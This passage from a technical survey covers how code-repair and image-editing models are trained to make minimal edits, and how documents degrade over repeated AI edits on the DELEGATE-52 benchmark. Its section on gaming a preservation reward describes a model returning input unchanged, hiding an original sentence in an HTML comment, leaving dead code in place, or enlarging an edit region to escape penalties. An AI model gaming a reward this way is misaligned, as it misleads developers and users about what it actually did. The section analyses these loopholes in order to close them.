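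Ke and colleagues reward a model for fixing bugs with small changes. A failed repair scores 0, and a working one scores 1, minus a penalty of at most 0.05 if it is larger than the other working repairs in its group. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts in a group pass, so the model learns to fix bugs before it learns to keep its fixes small. With a larger penalty of 0.25, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fixed 88.8% of the Python bugs instead of 91.2%, and fewer of its repairs were minimal.

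Zhan and colleagues instead reward the edit precision and bug recall described earlier, combined in a harmonic mean called F₁. The total reward gives F₁ a weight of λ and passing the tests a weight of 1 − λ. Both scores are first rescaled within each group of G attempts to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A passing repair then leads a failed one by at least 2 on the test score, and can trail it by at most √(2G) on F₁. It therefore stays ahead overall if

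2 × (1 − λ) > λ × √(2G)

which means λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G)). With six attempts the limit is about 0.37, and Zhan and colleagues use 1/3.

One study compared several methods on the same faulty programs, then gave each model 1,512 correct programs with a request to fix them. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B. The study's version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses rejection sampling.

| Training | Bugs fixed (%) | Edit precision (%) | Lines changed | Correct programs left alone (%) | Correct programs broken (%) |
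|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| SFT | 41.2 | 39.7 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 51.5 | 40.5 | 8.7 | 30.6 | 17.7 |
| RL, tests only | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| RL, Ke and colleagues' reward | 53.3 | 58.6 | 3.7 | 43.3 | 18.8 |
| RL, PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 13.5 |

Rewarding only passed tests made the model better at fixing bugs and worse at leaving correct code alone. Every training program contained a bug, so the model was never rewarded for changing nothing. The average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines on the training programs, though on the test programs it was slightly smaller than before training. Ke and colleagues found a much larger effect in Verilog, a language for designing chips. RL that rewarded only passed tests raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its attempts that worked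 and changed no more than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

PreciseCoder's lead over Ke and colleagues' reward is clear on the 4B model. On Qwen3.5-9B, it fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 59.3% for their reward, but edit precision was nearly the same (67.7% and 67.0%). The guarantee that working repairs rank first may not explain the lead. In a simpler version of the training, without the separate rescaling, weights from 1/6 to 5/6 gave almost the same results. Each program has only one faulty line, so a failed repair usually gets no reward for recall and would rarely outrank a working one even without the guarantee.

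The training also helped on larger tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the real Python tasks described earlier, PreciseCoder raised the share that Qwen3.5-9B solved from 25.9% to 32.7%, while tests-only RL raised it to 28.1%. After PreciseCoder training, the model's successful patches were on average 29% larger than the developers', compared with 58% larger after tests-only RL.

AdaPatcher, the system in *Less is More*, tries to find the bug before repairing it. One model puts a minus sign in front of each suspect line, and a second model uses those marks to repair the program. A final stage of preference training, similar to DPO, was meant to make the repairs smaller, but it raised the share of preserved lines only from 56.8% to 57.2% and slightly reduced accuracy. Each training pair contained a small correct repair and a larger incorrect one, so the model could learn to prefer correct repairs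 without learning to prefer small ones. When Zhu and colleagues applied this type of preference training to their own bugs, the trained model fixed 71.8% of the new ones with an excess of 0.064, worse than RL on both measures.

### Edit-GRPO's separate rewards for separate regions

Edited pictures can't be checked by running tests, so RL for image editors usually relies on a judge model. A single score for the whole picture doesn't show which part was good. *Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) divides both the score and the training according to where the edit belongs.

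Suppose the request is to remove the glass beside the bottle. The editor makes eight versions of the picture. For each one, a language model picks out the words that name the object to edit, and a segmentation model outlines that object in the original and in the new version. The edit region is everything inside either outline. If the request were to move the glass, the region would cover both its old and new positions.

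Each version then gets two rewards. The first, for following the instruction, comes mainly from a vision-language model that rates the edit from 0 to 5. The program averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the reward is 4.4, which lets training distinguish between edits that would otherwise both get a 4. A smaller part of this reward uses CLIP to measure whether the picture has changed in the direction of the instruction.

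The second reward measures preservation by comparing the new picture with the original only outside the edit region. It combines the average pixel difference with the SSIM and LPIPS measures described earlier.

Finally, the program compares each reward with the average for the eight versions and uses the difference to train the model only on the matching part of the picture. Suppose one version removes the glass perfectly but damages the price card, so that it scores one standard deviation above average for the glass and one below for the card. Added with equal weight, the two results would cancel out, and the model would learn nothing from this version. Separate updates strengthen what the model did around the glass and weaken what it did around the card.

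The table shows results on GEdit-Bench. "Nearly unchanged" is the share of pixels outside the edit region whose three colour values differ from the original by less than 20 in total. GPT-4.1 gave the last two scores, on a scale of 0 to 10. Edit-R1 is an earlier method that bases its reward on the whole picture.

| Editor and training | Nearly unchanged (%) | PSNR outside (dB) | Instruction | Overall |
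|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 57.56 | 22.36 | 6.58 | 6.04 |
| with Edit-R1 | 52.01 | 19.53 | 7.32 | 6.84 |
| with Edit-GRPO | 60.30 | 22.91 | 6.81 | 6.34 |
| instruction reward only | 52.54 | 21.23 | 7.02 | 6.44 |
| preservation reward only | 64.10 | 24.49 | 5.42 | 5.09 |
| both rewards added together | 57.90 | 22.80 | 6.63 | 6.15 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 56.69 | 21.61 | 8.23 | 7.70 |
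| with Edit-R1 | 50.97 | 20.53 | 8.34 | 7.77 |
| with Edit-GRPO | 63.04 | 23.07 | 8.40 | 7.83 |

On FLUX.1-Kontext, Edit-R1 followed instructions much better than Edit-GRPO but changed the image outside the edit far more. Its PSNR there corresponds to a typical error of about 27 brightness levels, compared with 19 for the untrained editor and 18 for Edit-GRPO. On Qwen-Image-Edit, Edit-GRPO was better on every measure in the table. On a second benchmark, ImgEdit, Edit-R1 scored higher on editing with both editors, and Edit-GRPO preserved more.

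Edit-R1 also uses a different training algorithm, so the rows with only one reward give cleaner evidence of the conflict between the two goals. Separate updates did better than adding the rewards together, mainly in the share of nearly unchanged pixels and the instruction score, while PSNR hardly differed. Among the preservation measures, the plain pixel difference mattered most. Adding it to the other two raised the share of nearly unchanged pixels from 53.5% to 60.3%.

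These gains are modest, since about 40% of the pixels outside the edit still changed noticeably, by the benchmark's threshold, after FLUX.1-Kontext was trained. The evaluation also uses the same two programs as training to find the edit region, and several of the same measures as the reward, so it would repeat any systematic mistake in the masks. One such mistake is leaving the glass's shadow in the protected area, which lowers an editor's preservation reward when it correctly removes the shadow.

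The preservation scores also exclude changes of text, style and tone, and edits that cover less than 1% of the picture. A new price on the price card could be excluded for both reasons.

### Gaming a preservation reward

A model games a reward when it earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The simplest way to game a preservation reward is to return the input unchanged. In Edit-GRPO's test with the preservation reward alone, the score for following instructions fell from 6.58 to 5.42, while the score for picture quality rose from 7.43 to 7.76 because an untouched photograph looks natural. The similarity reward in *ProductConsistency* had a similar effect.

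The usual defence against a model that changes nothing is to give no reward for preservation alone. In the code rewards, a faulty program returned unchanged fails the tests, and Ke and colleagues reward a small edit only if it works. For pictures, only the judge's assessment can show whether the requested change was made, so Edit-GRPO needs its instruction reward. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

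When Zhan and colleagues combined the tests with edit precision in the reward but left out recall, precision rose from 64.9% to 69.0%, but the model fixed 52.3% of the bugs instead of 55.3%. Rewarding recall without precision had the opposite effect, as the model fixed 57.2% of the bugs but precision fell to 52.2%. It is useful to track both precision and the share of bugs fixed during training, because either can improve at the other's expense.

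A model can also hide a copy of the original where a checking program will find it but a user won't see it. If the reward checks only that Maria's sentence appears somewhere in the output, the model could paraphrase her in the visible text and put the exact sentence in an HTML comment. If the reward checks that the text of `sale_price` is still in the file, the model could leave the old function unused and have the page call a new one. For pictures, a small copy of the original in a corner might raise a similarity score that ignores position.

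The remedy is to check what the user will get. For a web page, that means extracting the text as a browser displays it and requiring the quotation to appear once, beside Maria's name. For code, it means testing the function the page calls. For pictures, it means comparing each protected area with the same place in the original, or with the matching object if it has moved.

The boundary of the protected area can create another loophole. Edit-GRPO's edit region depends partly on the new picture, so a model asked to add a vase could draw one large enough to cover the price card. The card would then be inside the edit region, and losing it would not lower the preservation score. Limiting how much of the picture the region may cover would help.

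### What training adds to a good instruction

Prompting a model with an instruction takes almost no effort, so training has to achieve more than an instruction does. Ke and colleagues tested an instruction by asking models to "make minimal changes to the buggy code". The table shows the share of attempts that fixed the bug without changing more than the reference repair did.

| Model | Python (%) | Verilog (%) |
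|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the instruction | 62.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.7 | 36.7 |
| with the instruction | 66.5 | 38.0 |
| after RL with the edit penalty | 81.6 | 68.1 |

The instruction helped the small model a little, and training helped it much more. The Verilog gain may be inflated, because the test bugs came from the same collection of programs as the training data. The instruction lowered GPT-4's overall success rate on Verilog from 69.5% to 56.0%.

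When Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for "the minimal change", it fixed 8.3% of the bugs, up from 5.8% without that request, but its successful repairs became slightly larger. These are all old models, and newer ones respond to such requests much better, as the experiment with the extra clause showed.

Training still helps newer models avoid unnecessary changes. Zhan and colleagues asked every model in their main comparison for minimal edits, including the untrained ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the most bugs, 86.1%, but only 61.5% of the lines it changed were necessary. PreciseCoder training raised this precision from 49.8% to 79.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, which fixed 79.3% of the bugs after training.

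Zhan and colleagues found that changing the prompt did more than training to keep a model from editing correct code. Their prompt asks the model to check whether there is a bug and to return the code unchanged if there isn't. With this prompt, Qwen3.6-27B without PreciseCoder training left 75.5% of correct programs unchanged, up from 31.1%. PreciseCoder training alone raised the share to only 45.8%, and combining it with the prompt raised it to 80.4%. They tested the prompt only on correct programs, and it might also make a model overlook real bugs.

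A company can't retrain a model that it can use only through another company's service, but it can train a small model and pass its output to the other one. In AdaPatcher, a fine-tuned CodeLlama marked the suspect lines for GPT-4o. With these marks, GPT-4o fixed 67.6% of the bugs, up from 62.8% without them, and the share of its output lines that came from the original code rose from 27.4% to 48.7%.

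Zhan and colleagues similarly had their trained 9B model reason about each bug, then added that reasoning to the request to a stronger model. Precision rose by 12.4 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with little change in how many bugs they fixed. The training mattered, because reasoning from the same 9B model before training lowered the share of bugs Qwen3.6-27B fixed by 7.4 percentage points. The method delays every repair, since the small model typically writes about 4,000 tokens of reasoning before the larger one starts.

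## Damage that builds up over repeated edits

People often edit the same document many times. A shop's product listing may get new wording in spring, a translation in summer and a new layout in autumn, with each edit starting from the previous edit's output. If one edit changes "750 ml" to "760 ml", the mistake can't be detected from the new version alone, so the next edit will probably preserve it.

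Most of the experiments described so far measured single edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures what remains of a document after 20 edits in a row.

### A ledger split up and merged again

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split the ledger into one file per expense category. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, it has to merge those files into one ledger in date order. This is a round trip, so a perfect model would return the original ledger.

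A program then compares the returned ledger with the original. Here is an invented example of an error it would detect.

| Date | Expense | Original | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pizza for workshop | $84.10 | $84.10 |
| 5 March | Train tickets | $31.50 | $31.50 |
| 9 March | Pizza for volunteers | $48.10 | $84.10 |

Nobody has to write out the correct set of split files, because the original ledger is the only answer the program needs. Round trips can also follow one another. The next pair of instructions might convert the amounts to euros and back, starting from whatever ledger the model has just produced. After k edits, the score is

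score = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

The method measures only the net result of each pair of edits. If the model files the train tickets under food, merging by date can still restore the ledger and earn a perfect score. A model that made neither edit would also score perfectly. Laban and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 check 12,409 individual edits, and it judged that the models had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are usually easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. A developer who used round trips as a training reward would need a similar check.

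Some edits remove information needed to reverse them. For example, rearranging the sections of a report erases their original order. For these edits, the instructions require the model to record that information in a separate file.

### Comparing meaning in 52 fields

DELEGATE-52 has 310 real documents from 52 fields of work, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music, weaving patterns, crystallography and Python code. Each document is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long and usually comes with five to ten reversible tasks.

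Comparing the documents character by character would be too strict, because "0.2 kg of butter" means the same as "200 g of butter". Each field therefore has its own parser, a program that converts a document into structured data. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a great deal, but writing it as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't affect the score. Laban and colleagues tested the parsers by deleting parts of documents. Removing a quarter of the parts had to lower the score to 75% or less.

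General measures of similarity were poor substitutes for the parsers. On returned documents about as long as the original, a GPT-5.4 judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers' scores, and BERTScore's had only 0.28. Faults in the parsers could explain part of the disagreement, since this comparison treats the parsers as correct. But the judge may also miss small errors, such as one wrong amount in a long ledger, which would fit what Kaliutau found about small changes inside larger rewrites.

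### Results after 20 edits

Nineteen models each put every document through ten round trips. They had no tools, so they had to write out the changed files in full. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
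| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content. Results from the first round trip sometimes predicted later results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

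Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models often over-edit code when asked to fix a bug, a request that leaves room for extra checks and features, whereas the instructions in DELEGATE-52 specify the result precisely. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 also did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

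These results are for models available in early 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, but their DELEGATE-52 scores don't seem to have been published. They would probably score higher, because OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues made six versions of each of five documents, from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens long, and gave them to GPT-5.4.

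| Length of document | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from about 7 points to more than 31. The individual figures are rough because there were only five documents at each length, but the trend after 20 edits is consistent.

Including documents that the task didn't need also lowered scores. In the main test, each prompt contained 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary files. For the ledger, these included a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense reimbursement policy. Without the extra files, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher after two edits, but 6.3 points higher after 20, at 77.8. The other three models tested finished about 3 to 8 points higher. A test of one or two edits would therefore have greatly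 underestimated the harm.

Four GPT models ended an average of about 6 points lower when they had tools to read, write and delete files and run Python code than when they had none. Tools lowered GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4. The models opened less than a quarter of the irrelevant files, which should have helped them, but they needed two to five times as many input tokens and often wrote whole files by hand. GPT-4.1 did so in 75% of its edits and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

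### Most of the loss comes from sudden failures

GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% of the document after ten round trips. It would have kept about 56% (0.943^10) if every round trip had damaged the same share of what was still intact as the first did. One reason for the difference is that the damage is unevenly spread. In about 45% of runs, no round trip lowered the score by as much as 10 points.

Repeating tasks also raised the scores. Most documents have fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. GPT-5.4 ended with 87.1% when it did the same task ten times, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the tasks varied. The main results would probably have been lower if every document had ten different tasks.

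Drops of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for about 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and 86% of the losses for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These drops lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points across all runs. They occurred in only 55.2% of the runs, so the affected runs lost an average of about 48 points to them. Many documents therefore come back nearly intact while others lose half their content, and few score close to the average of 71.5.

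This makes spot checks unreliable, because the eleventh edit could be bad even after ten good ones, but checking every edit could prevent much of the damage. For the ledger, a program could compare the number of entries and their total before and after each split or merge. The wrong pizza bill would raise the total by $36.00, so the owner could reject that edit and try again from the last good version. The check would miss two amounts that had swapped places.

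Stronger models' errors are also harder to spot. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from incorrect content by counting elements, such as ledger entries:

coverage = returned elements / original elements, up to a maximum of 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a model is given a ledger of 100 entries, returns 95, and scores 0.80. Deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.15. In the 38 fields where such counts made sense, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A document that has lost a third of its entries looks too short, while one with wrong amounts looks normal. If a model deletes an entry and invents another in its place, the method counts this as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the difference between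 models was smaller. Deletion made up 28% of Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT-4o's.

The losses slowed in longer runs but didn't stop. In that experiment, GPT-5.4 had 72.9% left after 20 edits, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100, even though it was repeating the same few tasks.

### Does this apply to ordinary editing?

DELEGATE-52 includes edits as large as splitting a ledger into a dozen files, but few as small as replacing a price. It excludes edits that only add text, since a model could undo them by deleting the new text. Local changes probably do less damage. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6% on tasks that needed five. The loss of a quarter of a document is therefore a poor estimate of the damage from 20 small corrections. It is more relevant to an agent that regularly converts, sorts and reorganises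 files without anyone reading the results.

The tools in the experiment were also basic. They did not include a patch tool like the one described earlier, so to change one line, a model had to write a Python script or rewrite the whole file. Many of the tasks could also be split between a model and a program. To split the ledger, for example, a model could assign a category to each entry number and a program could move the entries, so the model would not have to reproduce any amounts. Laban and colleagues did not test such a system.

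Better software can prevent some kinds of damage. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer that sets in advance what an edit may change and saves only the exact version it has previewed. In 144 runs on documents in LaTeX, a format for scientific papers, the layer stopped every fault that the researchers had introduced. In a larger test with several models, ordinary patching methods each let through more than 100 faults, while a safe form of whole-file replacement completed fewer than 5% of the tasks. However, the layer doesn't ensure that the new content is correct, so it could still save a wrong amount in a part of the ledger that the model was allowed to edit.

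Another objection is that nobody told the models what to protect. The instructions don't mention that a later edit will reverse the current one, and they generally don't mark content as protected. An instruction like "copy every amount and description exactly" might well help, as a similar request did for code repairs. Its absence could explain a reworded description, but it hardly excuses a changed amount, because a bookkeeper asked to sort expenses into categories would not need to be told to keep the amounts.

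In May 2026, the three researchers responded to the discussion of their paper with Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human intervention, and say their tools don't represent systems built for a particular business. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and at less than 1% for Python. They add that they didn't measure whether the models completed their tasks or satisfied users, and that the results don't show that AI is useless for real work.

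These are fair limits on the claim. Microsoft Research adds that production systems can reduce the damage by checking the output and using specialised tools. This is plausible, especially since so much of the loss comes from a few large failures. But the post gives no measurements of such a system, so it doesn't show how much damage the checks and tools prevent.

### Round trips with pictures

Laban and colleagues also used their method to test nine image editors on six photographs. The tasks included giving trees autumn colours, replacing chicken with salmon and adding monsoon rain, each followed by an instruction to reverse the change. Half of the score came from structural similarity (SSIM), a quarter from the overall distribution of colours and a quarter from differences between individual pixels.

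After 20 edits, the best editor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, scored 30.4, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 30.0, and GPT-Image-1 scored 20.9. Much of the loss came in the first round trip, when eight of the nine editors lost more than the 20 to 40 points that turning a photograph grey would remove. Unlike the text models, these editors were explicitly told to change as little as possible beyond the request.

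These scores aren't directly comparable with those for text, because some of the picture edits can't be undone. Once salmon has replaced the chicken, the picture no longer shows what the chicken looked like. Even an ideal editor could only draw a different piece of chicken, which would score worse in the pixel comparison.

Libman and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a round trip. Ten objects are added to a photograph one at a time, and the editor then removes them in reverse order. The editor has to generate only what was behind each object, and everything else should look as it did in the original. In one garage scene, a method that restores slightly changed pixels also erased a parked car, and other methods shifted the colours.

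### How ACEdit reduces drift in pictures

*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) measures drift without reversing any edits. Its test, EdiVal-10, has 252 series of ten edits to real photographs. Each edit adds, removes or changes something local, and each series includes one or two objects that no instruction mentions. Those objects should look the same at the end as at the beginning.

Researchers attribute the drift over repeated edits to a mismatch between training and use. Developers usually train an editing model on clean pictures, but from the second edit onward it receives its own output, which contains small errors. The model handles this unfamiliar input less well and adds more errors, which carry over into the next edit.

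ACEdit therefore trains the editor on its own outputs. The editor starts with a clean picture and carries out ten instructions in turn, applying each one to its previous result. An instruction such as "add a vase" has many good results, so there is no single correct picture to compare with at each stage. Instead, a second editor, called the teacher, supplies the training signal. The teacher receives the original picture and all the instructions so far as one combined request, so it never depends on the damaged intermediate pictures.

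To train on a given edit, the program adds noise to the student's result. The teacher estimates what the clean picture should look like, and so does an auxiliary editor that has learned to imitate the student's typical results. Apart from scaling, the student's picture should then move by

correction = teacher's estimate − auxiliary editor's estimate

Both estimates involve removing the same noise, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels that part. This leaves the difference between the pictures the student tends to make and those the teacher would make from a clean original.

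Dorfman and colleagues applied this to FLUX.2 Klein 9B using only 96 synthetic pictures, each with ten instructions. Training updated the student 100 times and took about 4.4 hours on one processor. The table shows results after ten edits. Gemma 4 31B scored quality, consistency and instruction following from 1 to 5. The other two columns use DINO and LPIPS to measure how much the background and the objects not mentioned in the instructions differ from the original.

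| Version of the editor | Quality ↑ | Consistency ↑ | Unmentioned objects ↓ | Background ↓ | Instructions ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.73 | 3.03 | 0.314 | 0.351 | 3.31 |
| Untrained, restoring slightly changed pixels | 2.90 | 3.32 | 0.196 | 0.264 | 3.29 |
| ACEdit | 3.19 | 3.85 | 0.203 | 0.254 | 3.38 |
| ACEdit, teacher sees only the latest picture and instruction | 2.71 | 2.28 | 0.366 | 0.381 | 3.23 |
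| ACEdit, student also sees the original | 3.46 | 4.08 | 0.188 | 0.230 | 2.80 |
| ACEdit, trained on series of five edits | 3.23 | 3.29 | 0.265 | 0.334 | 3.25 |

ACEdit preserved much more than the untrained editor and followed the instructions about as well. Its quality score of 3.19 is fairly close to the 3.57 the judge gave the untouched photographs. Restoring pixels that had changed only slightly protected the unmentioned objects just as well, but it left pale, blocky patches on the wall after ten removals from another garage scene.

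The teacher needed the clean original. When it was given only the student's latest picture, consistency fell below that of the untrained editor, probably because the teacher treated the accumulated faults as content to preserve. Giving the original to the student improved preservation but undid earlier edits, so that a stool the user had made yellow turned blue again. Each new edit must preserve the earlier ones, which the original picture doesn't contain.

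ACEdit did not entirely solve this problem either. In one series, an edit meant to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added.

ACEdit's gains were smaller on another benchmark, LME-Bench. It succeeded at all ten edits in 53 of 100 series, compared with 49 for the untrained editor, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the ten edits in each series change the whole picture, such as its style or weather, which leaves less original content to preserve.

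Other open editors are much less stable. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, found that three of them completed all ten edits in only 3% to 15% of series, while GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro did better. These percentages depend heavily on which model judges the edits. The editor that Zhao and colleagues trained succeeded in 38% of series with GPT-4o as the judge, but in 10% when Dorfman and colleagues used Gemma.

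A picture can lose its original content over a long series of edits without looking worse. Dorfman and colleagues had the untrained editor replace a dog with a cat, move the scene from a living room to a beach, and then reverse both changes, repeating this cycle until it had made 40 edits. The dog and living room were no longer the original ones, but the last pictures still looked clean because the editor kept drawing new animals and backgrounds instead of copying old ones.
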